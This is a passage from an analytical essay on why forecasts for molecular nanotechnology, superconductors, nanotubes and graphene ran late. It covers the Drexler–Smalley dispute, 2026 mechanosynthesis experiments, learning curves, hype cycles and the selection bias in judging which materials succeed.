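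The predicted wait also didn't shrink as time passed. Drexler said 15 years in 1992, the median answer in 1995 was 15 years away, and Kurzweil's date in 2005 was 20 years away. In 2013 the science historian James Burke predicted that everyone would own a "nano-fabricator" by 2042, 29 years away. If the forecasters had been counting off the remaining steps, the wait should have become shorter. The Foresight retrospective raised the question of whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

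### "Possible" and "soon"

Drexler understood the weakness of his dates better than most of his readers did. The encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler* records that when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, Senator Al Gore asked what advances to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not how fast a research programme would get through a series of challenges. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications.

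Drexler's reply was honest, but a listener could easily miss that his estimate of fifteen years wasn't based on the calculations. The estimate is also hard to score, because Gore assumed generous funding in his question, which never came, and it isn't clear whether Drexler assumed it too.

Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, says more bluntly that timetables "can only be guessed at". Its examples include Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, sound designs that nobody could build in their inventors' lifetimes because the necessary machining didn't exist. Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, and the economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his description of it as working out "the timeless implications of known physical law". Drexler's model was Konstantin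 Tsiolkovsky, who published the physics of space rockets in 1903. His physics was right, but the first satellite didn't fly until 1957, and anyone who had taken his equations as a reason to expect one by 1920 would have been wrong by decades.

So a person could accept every calculation in *Nanosystems* and still have no good reason to predict 2010 rather than 2060. Smalley had remarked that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and that one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler used this remark against him at the end of his open letter. He was thinking of the second half, but the record in the table fits the first half just as well.

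### What the 2026 experiments did

A scanning tunnelling microscope reveals single atoms by moving a sharp needle over a surface and measuring the tiny current across the gap. In 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The atoms rested in dimples in a nickel surface without chemical bonds, so the letters could survive only near absolute zero. According to the 1991 chapter, the next big challenge was to form stable bonds in precise patterns.

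Researchers later swapped or moved single bonded atoms, but they seldom knew how the atoms at the tip of their needle were arranged, which made reactions hard to repeat. The Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies avoided this problem by reversing the roles of needle and sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) stood identical molecules upright on a silicon surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and can also react with it. In their main test, they tried to pull a single chosen hydrogen atom off the chip and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

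In May 2026 the company went on to adding atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a molecule with three legs, a rigid cage and a head of two carbon atoms, capped with iodine. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, and each transfer went like this:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating with pulses of voltage, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
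2. They stripped the iodine from one molecule, again with voltage, which exposed its reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They lined the molecule up with the bare spot, switched the voltage off and brought the two together, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper on each try and taking an image after each.
4. The carbon bonded to the silicon. As the chip pulled away, the bond between the carbon and the molecule's cage broke, and the pair of carbon atoms stayed on the chip.
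5. They moved to a fresh molecule for the next pair.

The researchers placed nine pairs this way to make an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also stacked a second pair on a first to make a four-atom chain, and built two such chains side by side. The success rate was 93% for a single pair and 84% for the hardest step, finishing the second chain. Overall, 327 of 351 attempts gave the intended result. The structures stayed in place for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. The researchers identified them by comparing microscope images with simulations, because no instrument shows the atoms and bonds directly.

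The company's companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), is more revealing about the dispute with Smalley. The researchers tried the same molecule on silicon without the hydrogen coating. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it tore a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The group could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. This is much what Smalley had warned about. The researchers then changed the tool, as Drexler had recommended. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which made a stronger bond, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

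*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on the company's papers, argues that the real question in 2003 was whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions outside water. Drexler was right about that, at least for these reactions. Smalley's list is still short, but it now has a few confirmed entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a pair of carbon atoms and extending a chain. All of them work on one kind of silicon surface, with two closely related tools.

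The experiments also count a little against Drexler's claim that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves. Whether the carbon stays on the chip depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, a difference of about 1%, and the bond that usually broke was the one calculated to be stronger. A designer with only the bond strengths would have predicted the wrong outcome, although longer simulations of the whole movement did produce the transfer.

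### How far that is from an assembler

An assembler as Drexler described it in 1986 would contain up to a billion atoms, about 56 million times as many as the X. If each transfer works 93% of the time, nine in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row about once in a thousand tries. To have an even chance of placing a billion atoms two at a time without a mistake, the failure rate would have to fall from 7% to about one in 700 million. A machine that could repair its mistakes could tolerate a much higher failure rate, and the Ottawa group has made a start by picking stray silicon atoms off the surface. Speed is as big a problem. At one minute per transfer, placing a billion atoms would take about 950 years, while Drexler's assembler was supposed to take 17 minutes.

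The equipment is also nothing like an assembler. People choose the sites and direct a laboratory microscope that is vastly larger than anything it builds. Each molecular tool works once, and chemists have to make new ones by ordinary synthesis. The products are small patterns on a surface, with no moving parts, so they can't help build anything else. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that once reviewed the field, did not count scanning-probe work as atomically precise manufacturing, because such work offers no programmable way to make objects of everyday size. The company has demonstrated one operation, but the assembler itself has not reached the demonstration stage of the six-stage ladder.

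### Why it is late

Proponents often blame politics for the failure to build the machine. Drexler says the public came to imagine nanotechnology as swarms of self-copying "nanobots" that would eat the world. By his account, researchers working on ordinary particles and coatings wanted to distance themselves from that image, so the organisers of the US nanotechnology programme spent "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. This explanation has some merit, but the work could also be done outside America. McKendree, visiting Hitachi's research laboratory in Japan, met a scientist who planned to build wires one atom wide with scanning-probe microscopes.

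The British physicist Richard Jones makes a similar point in *The slow road to digital matter*, written twenty years after Kurzweil's forecast. He asks why China hasn't built the machine if it is easy to build. An American dispute did not bind anyone in China, and proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career.

Money did matter to the one group that has made progress. According to a biography of one of its scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Ottawa company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which was already at work in 2008 and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The Canadian government has also supported it. Few investors would have waited that long. But the 18 years from 2008 to the carbon patterns are also evidence that money alone doesn't make the work quick. Freitas and Merkle, who co-wrote all three papers, thought in 2004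 that a whole assembler was plausible within two decades, but 22 years later they were helping to place 18 atoms.

A better explanation for the shortage of money is that there was nothing to sell along the way. Makers of superconducting wire could sell it for particle accelerators, and makers of poor graphene could put it in tennis racquets, but a partly built assembler would have been useless. Funders therefore had to judge the idea on theory, and many wouldn't. On the visit to Japan, McKendree kept hearing that people would take the field seriously once somebody built one of the components that Drexler and others had modelled. But building one took money, and little was available until that happened.

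Approaches that copied biology did produce useful results along the way. Jones describes how research on delivering cancer drugs in tiny self-assembling particles led to a few treatments, and then to the particles that carried the RNA in the covid vaccines. Drexler wrote that by 2006 researchers could design DNA strands that fold into precise structures of a million atoms, and make them in a single working day. Twenty years later, mechanical placement had reached 18 atoms. Drexler deserves some credit, since his 1981 paper recommended starting with designed proteins, and protein design has since become a thriving field.

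Jones thinks Drexler chose the wrong kind of machine, which is a deeper problem than underestimating the difficulty. In the warm water of a cell, random motion is violent, surfaces stick together strongly, and a moving part stops almost as soon as nothing pushes it. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and change shape, whereas Drexler borrowed gears and conveyors from large-scale engineering, where conditions are different. This is a strong objection to the medical robots in the bloodstream that Kurzweil's forecast relied on, but a weaker one to a factory in a cold vacuum, where the Ottawa experiments avoided most of these problems. However, keeping a factory at 4 kelvin would be expensive, and molecular manufacturing was supposed to make everything cheap.

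The main reason the assembler was never built seems to be that the science was harder than expected. The lack of products to sell along the way probably made that difficulty much slower to overcome. Hostile politics may have delayed the work by some years in the United States. A forecaster in 1995 could have foreseen at least the lack of products, because working out what could be sold before the assembler was finished requires no chemistry.

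In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones acknowledges that AI has made huge progress, while nanotechnology has barely moved. Some enthusiasts now expect advanced AI to deliver the nanotechnology as well. Jones finds that plausible if politics caused the delay, but much less clear if the original design was based on the wrong lessons from biology.

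## The forecasting errors that recur

The four technologies are late for partly different reasons, but eight mistakes recur in the forecasts about them. In a ninth, people were too pessimistic and dismissed some of the technologies shortly before they found a market. All nine mistakes are easy to see in hindsight, so a useful list also needs a question for each that somebody could have answered at the time.

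### The best sample and the average one

Laboratories publish their best results, which is reasonable because a record shows what a material can do, but factories have to work with ordinary samples. Suppose a laboratory accurately measures the strengths of 100 fibres, which follow a bell curve with an average of 10 units and a standard deviation of 3. The strongest will typically reach about 17.5, and newspapers will print that figure. A chain of all 100 fibres tied end to end will break at the weakest, which typically holds only about 2.5. The published figure is then about seven times the strength of the product.

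Length makes this worse. If each metre of superconducting tape has a 99% chance of being free of serious faults, a one-metre sample nearly always works, but only about one in 23,000 kilometre-long tapes has no serious faults (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Superconductor forecasts relied on tiny crystals and short wires, nanotube forecasts on single tubes, and graphene forecasts on flakes that physicists had peeled by hand. Molecular nanotechnology had no samples, so its supporters quoted calculated performance, which is even further from a product. For the other three, it would have helped to ask how big the sample was and how well the rest of the batch performed.

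### Yield and cost

When a product goes through several manufacturing steps, the yields multiply. The table shows ten steps, assuming that it costs $10 to take one piece through all of them and that faults show up only at the final inspection.

| Yield of each step | Good output after ten steps | Cost of one good piece |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | $11 |
| 95% | 60% | $17 |
| 80% | 11% | $93 |

A delicate new procedure that works four times in five is a good, publishable result for a researcher, but a manufacturer that needs ten such procedures in a row throws away 89% of its output. *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (Schmoch and Thielmann, 2012) lists the move from prototype to industrial scale and the lack of cheap production processes among the main obstacles to selling nanotechnology.

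Optimists usually answer that costs will fall as production grows, and they are often right. For many products, unit cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. This pattern is called the learning curve, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated it for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). If cumulative production grows by a factor X, unit cost is multiplied by X^ω, where ω is a negative number that differs between products. For solar panels ω is −0.380, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 23% (2^−0.380 ≈ 0.77).

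Suppose a new material costs ten times as much as the incumbent for the same performance, and its cumulative production grows by 40% a year. How long the material takes to match the incumbent's cost depends heavily on which product's learning curve it follows.

| Learning curve borrowed from | Cost cut per doubling | Growth in cumulative production needed* | Years to close the gap* | Years if the incumbent gets 5% cheaper every year |
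|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 15-fold | 8 | 10 |
| Solar panels | 23% | 430-fold | 18 | 30 |
| Carbon black | 17% | 4,100-fold | 25 | 55 |
| Magnesium | 9% | 43-million-fold | 52 | Never |

*If the incumbent's cost stays the same.

Enthusiasts tend to pick transistors or solar panels as the model for a forecast because everyone has heard of them. Lafond and colleagues warned that the products they studied came from published learning curves and were not a representative sample. They also left out products without a significant rate of improvement, so the real range of improvement rates is probably wider and less encouraging.

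Even the right curve gives a rough forecast. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error (in natural logarithms) of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is

σ √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ measures how much the cost jumps about from year to year. The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the slope. For solar panels σ is 0.145, so a ten-year forecast based on five years of data has a typical error of 0.145 × √30, or 0.79. That means the cost could easily be 2.2 times higher or lower than forecast. And this assumes that the forecaster knows future production, which nobody does.

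Nanotube powder is the exception. Around 2011, Lux Research expected nanotube prices to fall only by half in ten years, according to the American Ceramic Society's summary of a Nature article. Prices fell much faster, but the plastics industry still didn't buy. Manufacturing did hold back nanotube chips, large graphene sheets and superconducting tape. Drexler's cost estimates for the assembler assumed machines that rarely failed. In each case, a forecaster could have asked how many steps production required, what the yield of each step was, and how much somebody would have to buy at a loss before the price became competitive.

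### Competitors that keep improving

Forecasters often compare the new product they expect in ten years with the old product on sale today. In the last column of the learning-curve table, an incumbent that gets only 5% cheaper each year delays a material on the solar curve by 12 years. A material on the magnesium curve gets about 4% cheaper each year, so it falls further behind that incumbent every year.

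Silicon was the toughest competitor. A chemist in the same Nature article said that people had put trillions of dollars into silicon electronics, and compared graphene to a ten-year-old who has had six years of piano lessons and must now perform as a concert pianist. Liquid-crystal screens replaced bulky televisions before nanotubes could, and LED bulbs improved until they no longer needed graphene to cool them. High-temperature superconductors had to compete with older superconductors that were also improving.

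An incumbent technology can also win without improving. Schmoch and Thielmann describe a study which found that the decisive obstacle to fuel cells for cars was a moderate oil price rather than an unsolved problem in the laboratory.

Assemblers have never had to compete with anything because nobody has built one. Nanotubes in batteries are a counterexample, because carbon black's roundish particles couldn't match the nanotubes' long threads. To avoid the error, a forecaster should project the incumbent's price and performance to the planned launch date. This is usually the easier half of the forecast, since the incumbent has a record from years on sale.

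### Many uses and no buyer

Articles about wonder materials tend to list many possible uses, which makes the material seem like a safe bet. Suppose a powder has 20 possible uses, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, so "it will find commercial uses" is a good forecast. But if a factory needs at least five successful uses to sell its output, the chance is only 4%, and a company deciding whether to build the factory needs this second figure.

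Bayer's plant had this problem, and the company said when it left that the promising applications were too fragmented. Companies still sell graphene powder for many small uses. LG Chem, by contrast, had a battery maker lined up when it opened its plant. Makers of superconducting tape also eventually found a few large buyers in the fusion companies. The assembler is an extreme case, since its supporters expected it to make almost anything, but nobody could use part of one.

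In the 2019 article *What's Behind Technological Hype?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Jeffrey Funk, a writer on the economics of technology, suggested counting how many customers already use a technology and asking what they think of it. He also suggested looking at the suppliers' finances and comparing the cost structures of the new and old products. In 2010, the most useful version of these checks for Bayer would have been to ask for the name of one customer who would take 50 tonnes a year.

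### From "possible" to "soon"

Drexler's calculations were about the finished assembler, so they couldn't show how many problems stood in the way or how long each would take.

If a machine needs eight inventions, one after another, and each takes five years, it will arrive in 40 years. A forecaster who can see only the first three will predict 15. Ten years later, engineers have completed two inventions and discovered that they need two more, so the forecaster again sees three and again predicts 15 years. Both forecasts are too short, even though the forecaster made no mistake in the physics and counted the visible inventions correctly. This would explain why the predicted wait for the assembler didn't shrink between 1992 and 2005.

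Extending a trend line is another way to get a date without knowing the steps. Penzias did this, half seriously, with the temperatures of superconductors. The programmer Dan Luu graded the old predictions of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil did it constantly. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the yearly gains were roughly steady or shrinking. Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. But he picked those forecasters from memory, so they may not be a fair comparison.

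Graphene processors, by contrast, faced a physical obstacle from the start, because graphene has no band gap. Enthusiasts hoped to find a way around it. For the assembler, a sceptical listener in 1992 could have predicted a long wait by asking what the next step was, whether anyone had done it even once, and how long the previous step had taken.

### The wrong first use

One recurring error is to match a material's most extreme property with the most impressive use, expecting the strongest fibre to hold up a space elevator or the fastest conductor to replace silicon. Impressive uses are usually demanding, and early buyers tend to be those who can tolerate poor material or a high price. Makers of tennis racquets could use poor graphene, and phone companies could pay for a few thousand superconducting filters. Carbon fibre started slowly, found military buyers who cared less about cost, and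 reached large commercial markets only much later, according to the American Ceramic Society's summary.

A forecaster can therefore rank the proposed uses by how good and how cheap the material has to be, and start with the least demanding. The 2012 graphene roadmap ranked uses by the quality they required and got the order right. A forecaster using this method would have identified the racquets and perhaps the filters, but the largest markets for nanotubes and superconducting tape came from growth in other industries, electric cars and fusion, so missing them was as much an error about cars or reactors as about materials.

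### Words that change meaning

Broad terms make it easy to claim that a forecast succeeded. In 2012, Schmoch and Thielmann reviewed forecasts of the nanotechnology market in 2015 and found that the highest approached $3 trillion, about 5% of the world's economic output. They thought the size of a forecast depended more on how the market was defined than on the forecaster's mood. Lux Research had estimated that sales of raw nanomaterials were 0.5% of sales of the finished products containing them, and that sales of components made with them were about 20%. The same forecast could therefore describe a market of $3 trillion in finished products, $600 billion in components or $15 billion in raw materials.

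Critics can make this mistake too. Funk compares a 2001 US National Science Foundation forecast of a $1 trillion nanotechnology market by 2015 with actual graphene and nanotube sales of far less than $5 billion, a gap of more than 200-fold. But if the forecast was for finished products, Lux's ratio implies that they would contain only about $5 billion of nanomaterials, including many besides graphene and nanotubes. The forecast may still have been far too high, but Funk's comparison can't show by how much.

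The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, but Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Counting predictions that were a year or two late as "essentially correct" explains only about 8 percentage points of the difference.

Of the four technologies, graphene had the worst problem with loose definitions, since some of what was called graphene was actually graphite. "Nanotechnology" came to mean particles and coatings, so people could truthfully say it had arrived even though the assembler had not. Superconductors largely avoided this problem because a measurement can show whether a sample has lost its electrical resistance. Forecasters can prevent such confusion by writing down in advance what will count as fulfilling the forecast and who will measure it.

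### Who makes the forecast

Most people who know enough to forecast a new technology also gain from optimism about it. Funk names investors, consultants, business schools and university press offices, which often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away. Some people are also better able to spread such expectations than others, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that charismatic leaders often spread them.

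The published forecasts for a technology can be too optimistic even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten researchers estimate that a product is between 5 and 40 years away. Funders and journalists will be most interested in the ones who say 5, so the public record will be more optimistic than the field. An optimistic forecast may also help raise the money needed to fulfil it. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reviews research on how shared expectations guide and coordinate people working on a new technology. Early on, there are few measurements of performance, so people base decisions on what they expect the technology to do later. A laboratory that gives a cautious date may then lose its funding to one that gives an earlier date.

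Ignoring everyone with a commercial stake would have worked badly, even though the American superconductor firms with impatient investors gave the earliest dates and Bayer quoted an optimistic market forecast at the opening of its own plant. Horigami worked for Toshiba and gave one of the better forecasts of 1987, and company scientists helped write the graphene roadmap. Gschwend had no nanotubes to sell and still expected them to be everywhere. It's more useful to ask what the speaker will lose if the predicted date passes and the forecast hasn't come true. A company spending its own money may lose a lot, while a conference speaker usually loses nothing.

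### Giving up too early

The best-known chart of disappointment and recovery is the "hype cycle", which the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. In it, expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gently as people find practical uses. Anyone whose technology is out of favour can point to the chart and say that recovery comes next.

The hype cycle chart has done poorly in tests. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed every yearly chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", and that it seems to only because people misremember how technologies caught on.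 Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared high-temperature superconductors, gene therapy and internet telephony and found that the patterns varied a lot. Shi and Herniman point out that the chart's height can stand for either expectations or visibility, so it isn't clear what the chart measures.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never come out. If both figures are right, about half of technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). A Gartner analyst acknowledges in the company's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some never leave it.

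Disappointment does not promise later success, but a recovery rate of four in ten is far from zero, and many people treat it as zero. For example, The Economist listed carbon nanotubes among the technologies that had not come back in any meaningful sense, two years after IDTechEx had dated their first mass market. Nanotubes had returned as an additive that few people outside the battery industry hear about, so their tonnage recovered without the publicity. A test based on publicity will miss such recoveries.

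Schmoch and Thielmann report that an earlier study of patents by Schmoch found two separate booms in 22 of 44 complex technologies, with a decline between them. The first boom came mostly from scientific exploration and ended when sales were too small to justify the research spending. The second came from specific applications, often after a technical breakthrough. For industrial robots, the first boom peaked about 15 years after the earliest visible activity and the second started about 10 years after that peak, so anyone who judged robots between the two would have thought they had failed.

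Schmoch and Thielmann expected nanotechnology's decline to be short because governments and customers were supporting the technology. That was too optimistic for nanotubes, whose production capacity stagnated for years after 2011.

Funk made the opposite error about electric cars. In 2019 he included them among overhyped technologies, citing Tesla's losses and a price about three times that of the cheapest conventional car. He also noted that batteries were rapidly getting cheaper, which turned out to matter more. Electric cars went on to sell in the millions every year, and their batteries gave nanotubes a market. Funk's own list of questions included the cost trend, but he judged electric cars by their current cost.

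After a disappointment, forecasters need to find out what caused it. Graphene's lack of a band gap is permanent, but high prices can fall and new customers can appear. Bayer's decision to leave the nanotube business in 2013 was reasonable for a plastics company, but it was weak evidence about nanotubes, because Bayer had learned only that its own customers didn't want many of them.

### The errors and the four cases

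| Error | Superconductors | Nanotubes | Graphene | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the best sample for the average | Yes: crystals and short wires | Yes: single tubes | Yes: hand-peeled flakes | No: there were no samples |
| Leaving out manufacturing | Yes: long tape | Yes for cables and chips, no for powder | Yes: large sheets | Yes: failures and repairs |
| Assuming the incumbent stands still | Yes: older superconductors | Yes for screens and chips, no for batteries | Yes: screens and LED cooling | Untested |
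| Adding up uses without finding a buyer | Partly: fusion companies came later | Yes: Bayer | Yes: many small uses | Yes: a partly built machine had no use |
| Reading "possible" as "soon" | Partly: room-temperature hopes | Partly: space elevators | No: physics counted against processors | Yes |
| Expecting the wrong first use | Yes: cables and trains | Yes: strength and displays | Partly: the roadmap got the order right | Untested |
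| Letting the word change meaning | Rarely | Partly: two kinds of tube | Yes: graphite sold as graphene | Yes: "nanotechnology" |
| Relying on people who gain | Yes, with exceptions such as Horigami | Yes, with exceptions such as Gschwend | Yes: press notices and market reports | Partly: Smalley, a later critic, gave the earliest date |
| Giving up too early | Yes: the older kind, for hospital scanners | Yes: as late as 2024 | Too early to say | Too early to say |

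## Whether the four cases are typical

The four technologies can't show how often new technologies disappoint, because people remember them partly for having disappointed. Few people write about the early promises of neodymium magnets, which went from discovery to commercial production in about two years in the 1980s. Statisticians call this selection bias, which arises when a case's outcome affects its chance of getting into the sample.

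To see how large the effect can be, suppose enthusiasts promise that each of 100 new materials will change industry within ten years. Suppose also that the materials that never do are the most likely to become famous cautionary tales.

| What happened | Materials | Chance of becoming a cautionary tale | Cautionary tales | Share of all materials | Share of cautionary tales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
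| Arrived on time | 20 | 5% | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Arrived late | 40 | 10% | 4 | 40% | 19% |
| Never arrived | 40 | 40% | 16 | 40% | 76% |

A forecaster who knew only the cautionary tales would give the next material a 5% chance of arriving on time, when the base rate is 20%. One who studied only the materials that eventually succeeded would estimate too high a chance, about 33%, because 20 of those 60 were on time.

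Selection bias also weakens the list of recurring errors. Laboratories published their best samples in three of the disappointments, but they did the same with materials that succeeded, so the habit is a warning sign only if it is rarer among the successes.

The four cases also overlap. A nanotube is rolled-up graphene, and Smalley was both the leading promoter of nanotubes and the leading critic of assemblers. Because the cases share materials, people and funders, they provide less evidence than four unrelated cases would.

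### Four successes and another disappointment

The technologies below had different outcomes. They are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they can't supply a base rate either. But they show what an eventual success looked like while it was still behind schedule.

| Technology | First working version | Early buyers | Large market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon fibre | Mid-1960s | Military and sports goods | Airliners, from the late 1980s |
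| Lithium-ion battery | Mid-1970s (concept) | Camcorders, from 1991 | Portable electronics in the late 1990s, cars in the 2020s |
| Gallium nitride blue LED | Early 1970s, very faint | Displays, from 1993 | Household lighting in the 2010s |
| Silicon solar cell | 1954 | Satellites, from 1958 | Electricity grids in the 2010s |
| Fullerenes | 1985 | Laboratories, from 1990 | None by the end of 2026 |

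Carbon fibre is light and stiff, which suits aircraft, but according to McKinsey, a consultancy, it took more than 20 years to find appreciable use in airliners. It took more than 30 to become the main structural material of one, the Boeing 787. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene*, a summary of a forum on materials, describes a dilemma that partly explains the delay. Designers won't choose a material until it has been proven in service, which can't happen until a designer chooses it. Sports goods, where a failure is less dangerous, and military orders kept the producers going while aircraft makers waited.

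Lithium-ion batteries still looked like a partial disappointment in 2011. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a White House policy paper, used them as its example of slow progress. They had taken 20 years to reach wide use in electronics, and carmakers still hadn't fully adopted them. Anyone scoring the forecast "lithium batteries will power our cars" then would have called it unresolved after some 35 years, but within another 15 years electric cars were selling by the tens of millions.

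The blue LED arrived suddenly, after most experts had given up on gallium nitride, the material that made it possible. Red LEDs went on sale in the 1960s, but white light also needs blue. Researchers at the American company RCA made a faint gallium nitride device in the early 1970s, but the company then dropped the work. The crystals were full of defects, and nobody could make one of the two layers that an efficient LED requires. By 1992 most of the field had moved to another material, zinc selenide. Shuji Nakamura, an engineer at the Japanese company Nichia, later recalled a conference that year where about 500 people came to hear about zinc selenide and fewer than ten about gallium nitride. In November 1993, Nichia announced a gallium nitride LED about 100 times as bright as the blue ones then on sale.

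Gallium nitride emitted bright light despite having vastly more defects than zinc selenide, for reasons that physicists worked out only afterwards. The sceptics had a good argument, because defects on that scale ruin most semiconductors, but they were generalising from other materials. A forecaster in 1992 should have given their argument less weight than a calculation about gallium nitride itself. Graphene's missing band gap is a firmer obstacle, because it follows from the structure of a perfect sheet.

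Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated solar cells. When Bell Labs showed the first practical silicon cell in 1954, the New York Times wrote that it might lead to harnessing the sun's almost limitless energy. Fifty years later, solar cells produced well under 0.1% of the world's electricity. But in 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, and the world passed that in 2016, after 7 years instead of 21, for a delay ratio of 0.33. The agency's figure assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so it was partly a minimum that readers took for an estimate. Still, the agency kept publishing figures that were too low for years after the trend was clear. People who had learned to distrust solar promises were badly prepared for this growth.

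Fullerenes did worse than any of the four main cases except the assembler. They are hollow cages of carbon, the best known with 60 atoms, and their discovery earned Smalley his Nobel Prize. After physicists found a way to make them in quantity in 1990, people expected them to lead to lubricants, superconductors and drugs. They have since had only minor uses, such as in face creams and experimental solar cells. In the 41 years since their discovery, no buyer comparable to the battery industry has appeared.

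Comparing technologies at the same age is fairer than comparing them today. Graphene is 22 years old, counting from 2004. At 22, lithium-ion batteries were in laptops but not in cars, carbon fibre was just reaching airliners, and solar cells powered satellites and a few remote buoys. Graphene is clearly behind the batteries and roughly level with the solar cells. Its missed dates don't distinguish it from technologies that later succeeded, but fullerenes, which haven't succeeded, looked much the same at 22.

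### The 20-year figure

People in the field often say that a new material takes 20 years to get from discovery to market. The White House used the figure on its web page to promote the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme that set out in 2011 to halve that time. One of the initiative's slides cites *Bringing New Materials to Market*, a 1995 article in Technology Review, as the source of its dates. Thomas Eagar, a materials engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the article with a co-author.

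The article rested on nine examples spread over more than a century. The slide shows some of the kinds of product involved, including Teflon, Velcro, titanium and lithium-ion batteries. All of these reached the market, so the sample leaves out failures, which makes new materials seem quicker to succeed than they are. It also leaves out quick successes such as neodymium magnets, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from nine chosen examples which distortion is larger.

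The figure also covers different intervals in different sources. Eagar has described it to students as the time from first discovery to large-scale production. The National Science and Technology Council gave 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use, and the National Academies gave 15 to 20 years from invention to widespread adoption, compared with 2 to 5 years for a consumer product. Lithium-ion batteries took about 15 years to reach their first sale and a little over 20 to reach wide use in electronics, and it took more than 45 years for electric cars to make up a tenth of new car sales.

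The starting date can matter even more. The American Ceramic Society notes that a Soviet journal published a report of carbon nanotubes in 1952 and that a 1976 paper described growing them, long before Iijima's paper in 1991. The delay until the mass market that IDTechEx identified in 2022 is 70, 46 or 31 years, depending on which paper is the starting point. In 2016, five years after the government had promised to halve the time to market, NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* noted that there was still no consistent way to measure it.

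The best test of the 20-year figure is *Beating the System* (2005) by Musso, one of Eagar's doctoral students. Musso traced the 34 largest American uses of seven successful plastics and recorded how long after the plastic went on sale each use began. The average was 8.5 years and the median was 6. Twelve uses began within one to three years, and only five took 20 years or more. These figures don't refute Eagar, because Musso counted from the first sale rather than from discovery, but they show that the delay varied widely between plastics. Polypropylene reached all six of its largest uses within three years, while polystyrene took at least 18 to reach any of its three.

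Musso also found that early uses seldom became the big ones. Only two of the 34 big uses were their plastic's first application, and one of those counts only because its category is broad enough to include both marine rope and carpet. Price mattered less than expected. The longer delays came mostly from technical shortcomings and from the number of other companies that had to change how they worked. Musso studied only successes, partly because data on failed materials was scarce.

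Energy technologies are slower. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* that they took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. Nanotubes in batteries took 31 years, well inside that range.

So 20 years is a reasonable first guess for a material discovered before anyone needed it, if it succeeds at all. A material developed to meet an existing need can take much less time. Neodymium magnets, for example, replaced magnets made with cobalt, which had become scarce and expensive, in products people were already buying.

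### How old technology forecasts have scored

Studies of old forecasts avoid some of the selection problem by checking every prediction on a list. The share of predictions found correct still ranges from under 10% to about three-quarters.

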